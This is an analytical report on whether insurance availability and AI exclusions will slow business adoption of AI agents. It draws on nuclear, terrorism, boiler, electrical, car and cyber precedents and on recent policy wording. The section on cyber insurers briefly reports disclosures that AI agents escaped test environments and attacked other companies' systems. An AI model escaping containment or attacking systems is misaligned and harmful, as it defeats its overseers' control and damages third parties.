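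Many scholars of injury law think victims will struggle to prove that an opaque AI system was defective or that its seller was careless. They conclude that companies selling AI should pay for the harm it causes even when they are not at fault, a rule called strict enterprise liability. The companies would then have a reason to make their systems safer, and their insurers would compensate the victims. Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this leaves out the cost of the insurance. Many victims already have health insurance. If the seller's liability insurer also has to cover their medical bills, customers pay for the same protection twice, in their health premiums and in the price of the product. Strict liability would increase this duplication because far more claims would succeed. The rule would hurt the people it is meant to protect unless the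 added safety is worth more than the extra insurance.

Health insurers can often reclaim what they paid from a victim's award. This reduces the duplication, though lawyers and administrators take a share of the money. The remaining duplication probably varies a lot between countries, and it should be smallest for losses that victims rarely insure, such as lost income.

Liability law can change which agent a hospital should adopt first. At a loading of 0.4, the medication-review agent in the earlier hospital example was worth $460,000 a year and the customer-support agent $372,000. Suppose strict liability doubles the medication agent's expected loss to $200,000, because patients no longer have to prove negligence. The medication agent is then worth $320,000, so the hospital should start with customer support, even though neither the agents nor the insurer's loading has changed.

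Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, starts from the same overlap with health insurance and favors strict liability for some AI. He notes that health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so customers have no financial reason to avoid them, and the seller is better placed to respond to the cost. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue also argues that physical injuries from AI happen to one victim at a time and are insurable. He proposes a federal scheme modeled on workers' compensation, with fixed payments in place of lawsuits. Fixed payments would make claims easier to predict, which would address one of insurers' main complaints. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) likewise recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms.

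New liability also creates customers for insurers, since firms that can't be sued successfully have little use for liability insurance. Courts have begun to let lawsuits over harm from algorithms proceed past their early stages, and Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, expects this to raise demand for dedicated cover in industries that have overlooked the need for it. If Henson is right, insurance in these industries follows changes in the courts.

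### Where the two views disagree

Much of what has happened so far fits both views. Software firms would adopt agents early if capability and the low cost of checking decided adoption, and also if insurance did, because a failed test injures nobody. A driverless taxi company that stalls because it lacks compulsory insurance doesn't settle much either, since the law made the insurance compulsory. The useful evidence comes from cases where the two views lead to different predictions.

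| Where to look | If insurance decides | If capability, cost and law decide |
|---|---|---|
| Firm size | Mid-sized firms trail large ones by more in sectors where cover is poor | Mid-sized firms trail by about as much in well-insured sectors as in badly insured ones |
| After AI exclusions take hold | Firms whose policies now exclude AI slow down or withdraw agents, compared with similar firms whose policies haven't changed | Both groups carry on at the same pace, and those with exclusions bear the risk or buy separate cover |
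| Agents that work well but lack cover | They stay in trials until insurers offer policies | Firms deploy them, and insurers follow with policies |

If large firms adopted more AI than small ones, that alone would not show that insurance drives adoption, because large firms also have more data, more engineers and more tasks over which to spread the cost. The relevant test is whether the gap is wider where insurance cover is poor. The comparison should leave out firms with almost no assets, which may go ahead uninsured for the reason Shavell gives.

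Exclusions offer a cleaner test. Businesses usually renew their policies once a year, on different dates, so for some months otherwise similar firms will differ in whether their cover excludes AI. But a firm that never reads its renewal documents won't react to an exclusion, and might change course only after an insurer refuses a claim. Finding no effect in the first year would therefore be only modest evidence against the insurance view.

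The mismatch between capability and cover is the hardest to measure, because insurers tend to avoid agents that perform badly. Measuring it requires cases in which cover is missing for reasons other than poor performance, such as a shortage of claims data or a broad exclusion that an insurer applied to all customers regardless of their record. Insured agents that perform badly are less informative, since firms have good reason not to adopt them whichever view is right.

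## Whether insurers held back or sped up earlier technologies

Businesses are still working out how much insurance matters for AI agents, but for older technologies we know whether companies waited for cover or started using the technology before insurers covered it.

### Nuclear power before and after 1957

Until 1954 the federal government owned all US reactors and bore the cost of any accident. That year's Atomic Energy Act opened the business to private companies. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic division, told Congress that these companies would struggle to buy enough insurance, because one accident could cost more than a contractor or its insurer was worth.

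Utilities planned reactors anyway. In 1955 Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison in New York, said the lack of insurance would not stop his company from building one, though he thought smaller utilities might hold back. Con Ed was large, and he expected insurers to find a solution before the reactor started up three or four years later, when the danger would begin. But at a closed seminar organized by Congress in March 1956, he said Con Ed would build the reactor but not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction.

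By May 1956 insurers had formed three pools that together offered about $60 million to $65 million of cover per nuclear plant, when the most they had ever offered another industry was $15 million. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that a plant of 200,000 kilowatts, the size Commonwealth Edison was planning in Illinois, could cause $180 million to $900 million of property damage if all its radioactive material escaped. The pools would have covered between a fifteenth and a third of that damage.

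Members of Congress disagreed about what the insurers' caution meant. Representative Chet Holifield took it as a warning that reactors were unsafe, and wanted the government to build them at remote sites. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, thought that if an accident was as unlikely as the Commission said, a government guarantee would cost very little. Senator Henry Jackson replied that a small chance of an accident didn't make the damage small. This is why insurers held back even though the expected loss was low. They couldn't average out the maximum possible loss over only a few reactors.

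The Price-Anderson Act became law on September 2, 1957. Operators of large reactors had to buy $60 million of private cover, and the government promised to pay the next $500 million of damages. The Act also capped the industry's total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. James Ramey, a congressional staff director, suggested the $500 million figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars, and it had little basis in engineering.

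*The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), credits the law with removing the liability barrier to private nuclear power. It notes that power companies and equipment suppliers have repeatedly said they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit on liability. These companies benefit from the limit, so they had a reason to exaggerate. In January 1956 a panel advising Congress had concluded that two or three years remained before a lack of insurance could delay any substantial private project. Congress acted within that time, so nobody found out whether Con Ed would have left a finished reactor without fuel. Still, a company that had planned to go ahead without cover changed its mind after looking closely at the worst case, which is better evidence than a general complaint about insurance.

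Insurance cover alone was not enough for nuclear power to spread. According to EBSCO's reference article *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, industry spokesmen complained that nuclear plants cost too much, with insurance a major part of the cost. Utilities ordered few large reactors until the mid-1960s, when manufacturers offered prices that looked competitive with coal.

In 1975 Congress made the owners of large reactors promise to share the cost of any accident that exceeded the private insurance. By November 1982, when the 80th large reactor got its license, the private insurance and these promises came to more than $560 million and had effectively replaced the federal guarantee for large reactors.

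Each reactor site now buys $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme divide the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. After a $2 billion accident, the site's insurers would pay $500 million and each reactor's owner would owe about $15.8 million. The law limits each owner's payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so the owners could pay that bill within a year, though the full $158 million would take more than six. A court can add a 5% surcharge, which brings the total available to about $16.3 billion.

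The scheme's one serious test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after which the insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the private layer. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage, about 12 times what the American scheme could pay. Congress has promised to consider further relief if the money runs out, so the government is still the backstop for the worst accidents. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

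### Terrorism cover after September 11, 2001

The terrorism case concerns buildings rather than a new technology, but it shows what happens when insurers suddenly withdraw cover that businesses had taken for granted. Before the attacks on the World Trade Center, American insurers thought the risk of terrorism was so low that they covered it in ordinary commercial policies without charging for it. The attacks then cost them about $50 billion, of which reinsurers were expected to pay about two-thirds.

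In October 2001 insurers asked every state for permission to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Most reinsurers stopped covering terrorism when they renewed their contracts at the start of 2002, which left insurers with the risk. Forty-five states had agreed to the exclusion by February 22, Richard Hillman of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, testified that month. The standard wording removed all cover for an attack that did more than $25 million of damage or caused 50 serious casualties. But nearly every state still required workers' compensation insurers to cover injuries at work whatever the cause, and about 30 required fire insurers to pay for fires that terrorists started.

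According to *Terrorism Insurance* (Hillman, 2002), a New York contractor could not find terrorism cover at any price for a planned 30-story apartment building, so its bank refused to lend and the contractor couldn't hire the about 500 workers it needed. In another case, the buyer of a large property needed $300 million of cover to satisfy a lender and was quoted $6 million for it. He had budgeted $750,000 for all of the building's insurance, and the sale fell through.

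The second buyer could get insurance but couldn't afford it. The quote was 2% of the amount insured. Before any loading, that would be a fair price if terrorists were likely to destroy the building once every 50 years. The operator of a nuclear site with one reactor now pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.22%. Few buildings face a 1-in-50 chance of destruction each year, so most of the quote was probably a charge for uncertainty. Insurers told the GAO that they had too little experience to set a sound price.

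Owners of existing buildings mostly kept operating. Some bought a fraction of the terrorism cover they needed, and others went without, even when that put them in technical default on their loans. When the owners of a Midwestern mall bought a policy that excluded terrorism, their lender bought a $100 million terrorism policy itself and demanded that they repay the $750,000 premium. A court temporarily blocked the demand. The shortage hurt new deals most, because a bank that had not yet lent the money could refuse to lend it.

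The evidence on how much construction stopped is weaker. Many of the firms spoke to the GAO only anonymously, and the GAO could not verify every case. Owners and lenders also wanted federal help, and office construction was weak anyway after the 2001 recession. Hillman said the effect on the whole economy was still unclear. Three months later, Congress's Joint Economic Committee was more definite. It said in *New JEC Study Analyzes Scarcity and Cost of Terrorism Insurance* (2002) that the lack of cover was already stopping major property and construction deals across the country. In October, President George W. Bush pressed lawmakers for a federal guarantee to restart stalled projects, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Terror insurance at issue* (2002).

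Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. Insurers had to offer terrorism cover, and in return the government agreed to pay 90% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, as ACHR News explains in *Terrorism risk insurance and construction*. The GAO's 2004 follow-up, *Terrorism Insurance*, concluded that the Act had made cover easier to get, especially in the big cities that seemed most at risk. Most businesses still declined to buy it in the first year, which suggests that many had never considered it essential and that demand came largely from lenders.

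Airlines had a shorter insurance crisis after the September 11 attacks. The US government closed the country's airspace that day for security reasons and began reopening it two days later. Then, on September 17, insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they would pay no more than $50 million for damage that war or terrorism caused to people and property outside the aircraft. The US and several European governments took on the risk above that limit within days, and the planes kept flying, although Trout and colleagues describe the loss of terrorism cover as having grounded aviation. Airlines might well have stopped flying if governments hadn't stepped in, since the leasing companies that own many aircraft require cover.

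### Steam boilers and electrical equipment

Factories and steamboats had used boilers for decades before anyone in the United States specialized in insuring them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company started in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people. Steam power is therefore an awkward example for CSIS's claim that insurance has accelerated every transformative technology since steam.

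The company sold inspection together with insurance. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracked plates and faulty safety valves, and owners had to make repairs to get cover. The arrangement worked well because a boiler shows visible signs of danger and changes slowly between visits. An explosion usually destroyed only one factory or ship, so the insurer could pool the losses.

Insurers could inspect only the boilers of owners who wanted insurance. An explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, almost 40 years after the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened. The state then wrote its own boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a national code about a decade after the explosion.

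Electricity followed a similar course, but faster. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. Early wiring caused fires, and fire insurers had to pay for them. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had worked for insurers, used their money to set up what became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago. It tested samples of lamps, switches and wire, and listed the products that passed. In 1896 fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, and many towns later made its model codes law.

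Insurers had more power over electrical equipment than over boilers. Building owners usually wanted fire insurance, and their lenders often required it, so insurers could object to dangerous wiring without selling a new kind of policy. According to CSIS, insurers still grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and set prices accordingly, which gives local governments a reason to enforce them.

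Insurers therefore helped make both technologies safer, and people were probably more willing to buy a lamp they could trust not to burn the house down. It is much harder to show that insurers sped up adoption, because nobody can observe how fast Americans would have wired their homes without the laboratory, and falling electricity prices also encouraged wiring.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines whether insurance reduces accidents, not whether it speeds up or slows down adoption. He argues that it can do so only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates, which depends on the type of buyer, risk and insurer and on how the market is organized. He finds the most potential in catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's customers, such as a factory's neighbors, because they can't punish the firm by taking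 their business elsewhere. Boiler explosions fit this description well. A faulty lamp mostly hurts its buyer, but buyers couldn't judge the wiring themselves, and the laboratory's listing gave them that information.

### Cars and business on the internet

Americans bought cars without waiting for insurance. Insurers sold the first car liability policies in the late 1890s, but no state required drivers to buy one until Massachusetts did in 1927, when the country already had about 20 million cars. New York followed only in 1956. Every state except New Hampshire has since adopted a mandate, according to CSIS.

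Massachusetts required drivers to carry insurance because uninsured drivers were injuring people and couldn't compensate them. The lack of insurance had cost victims a lot of money but had done little to keep drivers off the road. A driver with few savings, like a start-up with almost no assets, had little reason to wait for a policy. Cars were already in everyday use by the time of the mandate, so it had to fit around them.

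Businesses moved onto the internet in much the same way. Amazon and eBay opened in 1995, and the first cyber policies appeared a couple of years later. Online sales grew from less than 1% of US retail sales in 2000 to about 11% in 2019, while cyber insurance remained a specialty product for most of that period.

Insurers also removed cyber losses from ordinary policies during this period. CSIS dates the first narrow exclusions to the late 1990s and the growth of a separate market to the 2010s. Large parts of the economy lost silent cover for a new technology, as CSIS fears will happen with AI, but there is no sign that companies went back offline. However, the exclusions came in gradually, and companies could often buy separate cover by the time the broader ones arrived. Insurers seem to be moving faster with AI.

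Large companies could also pay for their own cyber losses. The 2013 data breach at the retailer Target cost it about $292 million, of which insurers covered about $90 million. Target had sales of more than $70 billion a year, so the remaining loss of about $200 million hurt but didn't threaten the company. Customers whose details leaked bore some of the harm, which gave companies even less reason to hold back.

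A cyberattack can also hit many companies at once. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to businesses around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. Some insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. The companies it hit rebuilt their networks and carried on.

### What separates the technologies that waited

| Case | Worst single loss | Operators | Who insisted on cover | Could operators pay? |
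|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1956 | Up to $900 million, against about $60 million of cover | A few utilities | The utilities and their suppliers | No |
| New buildings, 2001–02 | A whole building, often worth hundreds of millions | Many developers | Lenders | Rarely, since they build with borrowed money |
| Steam boilers | A factory or a ship | Thousands of firms | Almost nobody at first | Sometimes |
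| Electrical equipment | A building, occasionally several | Thousands of firms, later most homes | Lenders and fire insurers, later building codes | Sometimes |
| Cars before 1927 | A crash | Millions of drivers | Almost nobody | Often not, so victims went unpaid |
| Business on the internet | One firm's data or sales, occasionally many firms at once | Millions of firms | Some customers, mostly from the 2010s | Large firms could |

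The size of the worst loss matters mostly relative to what the operator owns. A reactor accident could have bankrupted even a rich company like Con Ed. A car crash could also bankrupt a driver, but people drove anyway. The difference is probably that a utility had a great deal to lose and directors whose job was to protect it, while a driver with no savings had little for a court to take.

The number of operators affects how easily insurers can cover a technology. Insurers could pool the crashes of millions of cars, but with only a few reactors, one accident would have used up many years of premiums. A small industry can organize more easily, though. In 1956 Congress could invite the utilities, their suppliers and the insurers to a two-day seminar and settle much of the problem there.

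An insurance requirement holds back a technology only if it applies before insurance is available or after insurers withdraw it. Lenders' contracts already required insurance when terrorism cover disappeared, so new loans stopped at once. Drivers faced no insurance requirement for the first 30 years of motoring. In 1956, the utilities and their suppliers refused to proceed because of the losses an accident could cause them, although no general law required them to insure. A large enough potential loss can therefore delay a technology even when nobody outside the company requires insurance.

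The NotPetya cyberattack complicates the argument that correlated losses will slow the adoption of AI. A fault shared by many customers mainly hurts their insurer, because each customer bears only its own loss. A company choosing an online payment system therefore had little reason to care that thousands of others used the same one, and the same goes for a company choosing an AI model. Correlated losses could make AI insurance scarce or expensive without making adoption riskier for any one firm. They would then slow adoption only among firms that need insurance, for example because a lender requires it or because they are too small to absorb a large loss.

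### Which precedents fit autonomous AI

The closest precedent for AI agents that do office work is business on the internet. A firm can usually start using such an agent without anyone's permission, and most mistakes cost less than the firm is worth. The precedent suggests that these agents will spread before insurers offer adequate cover for them, and that customers will bear some of the uninsured losses. The comparison is weakest for firms that sell professional advice, because such a firm could go bankrupt by repeating one wrong answer to thousands of clients.

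Driverless cars and trucks cause the same kinds of losses as ordinary ones, usually one crash at a time, and insurers know a lot about crashes. But insurance rules were in place before the first driverless vehicle carried a passenger, so driverless vehicles can't repeat the history of the car. Their operators are also fleets with assets rather than millions of individual drivers, so more of them could pay for crashes themselves. Unlike a tired driver, a software fault could cause many similar crashes at once.

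Warehouse robots and hospital machines are closer to boilers and electrical equipment. The people they injure are mostly nearby, and insurers already cover the buildings and workers around them. An insurer could send an inspector or require a tested model. Inspection would be less reliable than it was for boilers, because a boiler changes little between inspections, while a robot's developer may replace its software several times. Laboratory testing of samples has a similar weakness, because two copies of the same agent can behave differently if their owners give them different tools and instructions.

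Nuclear power is the closest match for AI systems that could cause a disaster larger than their owners could pay for, for instance by failing while in control of a power grid. Developers of the most capable models also face potential losses of this size, but they have kept releasing models without full insurance, whereas utilities were unwilling to build reactors without it. One likely reason is that regulators limited what a utility could earn, so a successful reactor would have brought it only a modest profit, while an accident could have bankrupted it. AI developers and their investors expect far larger gains.

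The Price-Anderson arrangement would also be difficult to copy. It works because the NRC knows where every reactor is and can bill its owner after an accident elsewhere. Nobody has a list of all the firms that use AI agents, and a small firm couldn't pay $158 million. A regulator could bill the model developers instead, but just three companies supply the models for most deployments. To match the $15 billion that the owners of 95 reactors now promise, each would have to owe about $5 billion. The largest could afford that, but a single faulty model could both cause the accident and bankrupt one of the three companies meant to pay for it.

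AI also leaves insurers and lawmakers less time to prepare than nuclear power did. Con Ed could spend years building a reactor while Congress and the insurers negotiated, because the danger began only when the fuel was loaded. A company can give an AI agent access to its systems in an afternoon, so most companies that deploy agents will probably have started before any similar negotiation ends.

That makes a sudden withdrawal of cover, like the one after September 11, a more realistic worry than a long wait for first cover. Commercial policies had covered terrorism at no extra charge, mostly unnoticed, until the attacks led insurers to exclude it. Within months, lenders were asking about terrorism cover. CSIS thinks correlated AI losses resemble terrorism more than ordinary accidents. After a large AI accident, a trucking company that had bought driverless trucks with a bank loan might keep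 running them, as the owners of existing buildings kept operating theirs, but find that no bank would lend it money to buy more.

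## How ordinary business policies treat AI: silent cover and exclusions

Most commercial policies still cover AI silently, as they covered terrorism before September 2001, but American insurers have started to exclude it. An exclusion that has been filed with state regulators, or even approved by them, doesn't change what a deployer can claim until it is in the deployer's policy.

### How much risk sits in silent cover

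Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies not designed for them. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this exposure is concentrated in cyber, directors and officers (D&O), general liability and technology E&O (professional liability for technology companies) policies.

Rosanes gives no method for the figure, which can only be a rough judgment because insurers have very little claims data on AI. It is still plausible, because so little affirmative cover exists. If insurers had sold $1 billion of AI-specific limits, the silent share would pass 90% once ordinary policies carried more than $9 billion of exposure. But the share does not show how large the losses would be, and some people in the industry think the warnings are overstated.

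A deployer pays nothing extra for silent cover, at least until it makes a claim. If the hospital in the earlier example had policies that silently covered both of its agents, it would keep the full saving from each and would start with medication review, which saves more. The insurer would carry that agent's $100,000 of expected loss without charging for it. While silent cover lasts, insurance probably favors the riskier uses of AI rather than slowing them.

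The deployer can't be sure that the policy will pay, though. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks a failure in a logistics platform might fall under either cyber or property insurance, and that a privacy claim over biometric data might fall under cyber, technology E&O or general liability. When several policies might apply, each insurer can argue that another should pay. Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about $25 million in 2024 when criminals impersonated its executives on a video call and an employee sent them the money. Rosanes expects insurers and policyholders to argue over a loss like this, because the employee made the transfer willingly.

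Untested wording can also leave a business without cover. In February 2026 a Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers had no duty to pay for its legal defense against claims over its social media platforms. General liability insurance usually pays only for accidents, and the people suing Meta allege that it deliberately designed its platforms to be addictive. An AI deployer could have the same problem. If a clinic stops having nurses check an agent's advice and the advice then harms a patient, the patient's lawyer will want to show that the clinic knowingly took a risk to save money. The stronger that case is, the more easily the insurer can argue that the harm was not an accident, even if the policy doesn't mention AI.

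### What underwriters think they are carrying

In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that underwrite at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members about AI losses. It got 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Members could choose among 65 scenarios, too many for so few replies, so the association analyzed only the four that drew the most. It scored each scenario out of 5 for plausibility and for size of loss, then multiplied the two scores.

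| Scenario | Plausibility | Size of loss | Combined score (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a client wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.7 |
| An AI malfunction takes a firm's systems down | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.8 |
| A self-driving car injures its passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.2 |
| A firm recalls a product that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.6 |

None of the scores reached 13, where the association's "major" band begins. Underwriters called the customers' precautions inadequate in only 18% of all responses. They worried most about professional advice, where 58% thought a loss might use up the whole policy limit. The percentages for that scenario fit a group of 19 people, so the 58% would be eleven underwriters. The percentages for the self-driving car fit a group of eleven, three of whom thought the precautions were inadequate.

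The survey is decent evidence that underwriters at Lloyd's were not alarmed in 2025, but weak evidence about the risk. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because insurers collect little information on how their customers use AI. The association also told them to assume that the policy covered the loss, so their answers don't show what they would be willing to insure. And in 86% of responses, they predicted that customers would use more AI within two to three years.

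### Generative AI against Berliner's criteria

A risk can be hard to insure even if it causes only modest concern. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, Geneva Association, October 2025), which also contains the survey of buyers, assesses generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for insurability and finds that it violates three under traditional insurance models: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS counts some problems with five of the remaining criteria and minimal problems with one.

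CSIS lists the three failures inconsistently. Its detailed discussion names the same three as Jia and colleagues, but its key judgments replace average loss with loss frequency and describe the other six as at risk. The difference matters because loss frequency is the easier problem. Jia and colleagues think it is hard to estimate now because there is too little data, but they expect enough losses in the medium term for insurers to learn from.

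Their reasons for the three failures, all on actuarial criteria, are fairly general. Faulty code from an AI system could disrupt services on a huge scale, a single incident could bring heavy fines or reputational damage, and insurers struggle to check how a business manages its AI. The authors call the exercise inherently subjective and accept that others might grade some criteria differently. They also think older, narrower AI, such as software that forecasts demand from past sales, is much easier to insure.

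Average loss may be less of a problem than the grade suggests. CSIS supports the grade with losses ranging from Air Canada's 812 Canadian dollars to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and attributes them all to AI that confidently generates false content. That description fits the airline's chatbot. But Arup, also on the list, lost $25 million to criminals who faked a video call, and Anthropic settled a copyright claim over books it had copied. Abraham and Sharkey want courts to treat these three risks separately. An insurer that priced them separately would probably find the losses from each less erratic than the combined losses.

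### The grid of 14 risks and eight policies

Jia and colleagues also reproduce a grid of 14 AI risks and eight types of business policy, adapted from a 2023 analysis by the broker Aon. By CSIS's count, 13 of the 112 cells are marked as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded unless the buyer adds customized cover. CSIS says the grid shows insurers retreating from AI.

That reading is hard to defend. The analysis dates from 2023, before the current wave of exclusions. Most of the 90 cells are also empty simply because each policy covers only certain kinds of loss. Employment insurance, for example, has never paid for patent infringement. If each of the 14 risks had one policy that fully covered it, the grid would have 14 available cells and 98 exclusions, yet a firm that held all eight policies would have no gaps.

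CSIS says that some AI risks have no cover under any of the eight policies, and that a firm whose AI loses the firm's money needs a separate crime policy, which most businesses don't buy. In 2023, cover for bodily injury and damage to physical property was available under general and product liability policies, but the new exclusions remove it.

### What the exclusions say

Most American insurers build their general liability policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. ISO published optional generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of the three main forms:

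- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (which includes defamation and copying in advertisements) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes injury and damage caused by a firm's products or completed work, such as a ceiling that collapses after the builder has left.

ISO defines generative AI as any machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Agents built on language models easily fit that definition. It is less clear whether a warehouse robot does, because it mainly produces movement. In July 2026 Verisk was drafting further exclusions aimed at agentic AI, which might settle that question.

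The phrase "arising out of" gives these forms most of their breadth, because AI needs only to be one of the causes of a loss, however small its share of the job. Suppose an engineer uses AI to help draw a steel connection, a colleague checks and approves the drawing, and the connection later fails. Gallagher, an insurance broker, warns that the insurer may still argue that the loss arose out of generative AI.

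Some insurers go further. W.R. Berkley's exclusion, written for policies such as directors and officers (D&O) insurance, removes coverage for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product or service that incorporates it, as much business software now does. The word "alleged" matters because an insurer's duty to defend usually depends on what the lawsuit claims rather than on what turns out to be true. If an investor sues a company's directors and mentions in passing that the directors relied on a chatbot, the insurer could refuse to pay for their defense even if they had never used one.

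Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote a similar clause that applies only to generative AI used by the policyholder. Read literally, it would leave a firm covered for losses caused by a supplier's AI. Definitions of AI also vary, and Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers for insurance buyers, points to one insurer's definition so broad that it could include software companies have used for years.

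Insurers will not win all of these disputes, because American courts tend to read exclusions narrowly and resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favor. Buyers with some bargaining power can also get the wording changed, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A small plumbing business is unlikely to have that power.

### Filed, approved and in use

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, among them Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway. It also cites an April article in *The Information*, which found that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. Regulators mainly check that a policy's wording is lawful and clear, so the high approval rate shows that states won't block the exclusions but gives little indication of how many insurers will use them.

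AIG told regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that related claims would probably grow. It secured the right to exclude the technology, then said it had no current plans to do so. Filing costs an insurer little and lets it act quickly if claims start to arrive, so many other insurers that filed may also have no current plans to use their exclusions. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, thinks the filings mean insurers will use the exclusions soon.

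The best data on the spread of generative AI exclusions come from Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors. It counted 4,078 state filing records for these exclusions as of July 31, 2026, up from zero a year earlier, and 2,369 of them were already in force (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, 2026). The records cover the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota.

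An insurer that files one form in 50 jurisdictions creates 50 records, so the total averages about 82 per jurisdiction. A record in force means that an insurer may use the exclusion in that state, not that any customer's policy includes it. But the count leaves out insurers in the non-admitted market, which handles unusual risks and doesn't have to file its wording in the same way. Exclusions could be more common there.

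Nobody seems to have published a count of the renewals that carry an exclusion. Thousands of general liability policies already have ISO's wording, according to the headline of a September article (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The United States has about six million businesses with employees, so 10,000 policies would reach roughly one in 600 of them. CSIS expects exclusions to become the norm at the next round of renewals, and the numbers so far neither support nor rule that out.

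The change may have gone further in professional liability, where research by the broker Willis, cited by Rosanes, found that insurers moved from silence about AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover into their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

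Cyber insurers are still deciding how to treat AI agents. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. It is unclear whether an agent counts as an attacker. Cyber policies often cover intrusions by outsiders, but a company's own agent has permission to be in the company's systems, so damage it does there might not qualify.

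### The argument over excluding AI

Brokers, who are paid to find cover for their clients, have been the most vocal critics of AI exclusions. In October 2026 John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, one of the largest brokers, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that most AI risks are versions of old ones, and that insurers won't be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss.

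Studer's argument seems right for everyday accidents. If a delivery firm uses AI to plan its routes and a driver hits a cyclist on one of them, the exclusion could lead to a long dispute over the route planner, even though the driver caused the crash and the AI barely changed the odds of it.

Insurers answer that past claims are a poor guide to a risk that can cause many losses at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system that passes a whole production run of defective goods. A human inspector might have missed one bad unit, but the system's error leads to thousands of identical claims. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, found that general liability insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks. Such an insurer is covering AI losses without charging for them, and an exclusion would protect it more completely than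 a limit on its total payments for those losses.

Both sides can find support in the lawsuits. Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, counts a 978% rise in cumulative American cases involving generative AI between 2021 and 2025. But most of the harm so far seems to have come from sources other than ordinary businesses using AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that such businesses barely appeared in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. So insurers are withdrawing cover from plumbers and accountants partly because of lawsuits against AI developers. That may still be prudent, since most businesses have only recently started to use AI agents, which can do more harm by acting for a business than chatbots can by advising it. But the record so far suggests that insurers could drop many exclusions at little cost if the feared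 claims don't appear.

### Which sectors the exclusions touch most

An exclusion matters to a sector if firms there depend on the policy that contains it and their AI could cause the kind of loss it excludes.

| Policy | Position in late 2026 | Firms with most to lose |
|---|---|---|
| General liability: injury and damage | ISO exclusions on file in almost every state | Builders, manufacturers, property managers |
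| General liability: advertising injury | As above, sometimes through the narrower form | Marketing agencies, retailers, publishers |
| Professional liability | Insurers split between explicit cover and absolute exclusions | Lawyers, accountants, architects, consultants |
| D&O | Some insurers have filed broad exclusions | Companies too weak to reimburse their directors |
| Cyber | Insurers are reviewing wording, and some have added AI cover | Software, finance, online retail |
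| Motor and workers' compensation | ISO's general liability forms don't apply | Trucking and taxi fleets, warehouses with injured staff |

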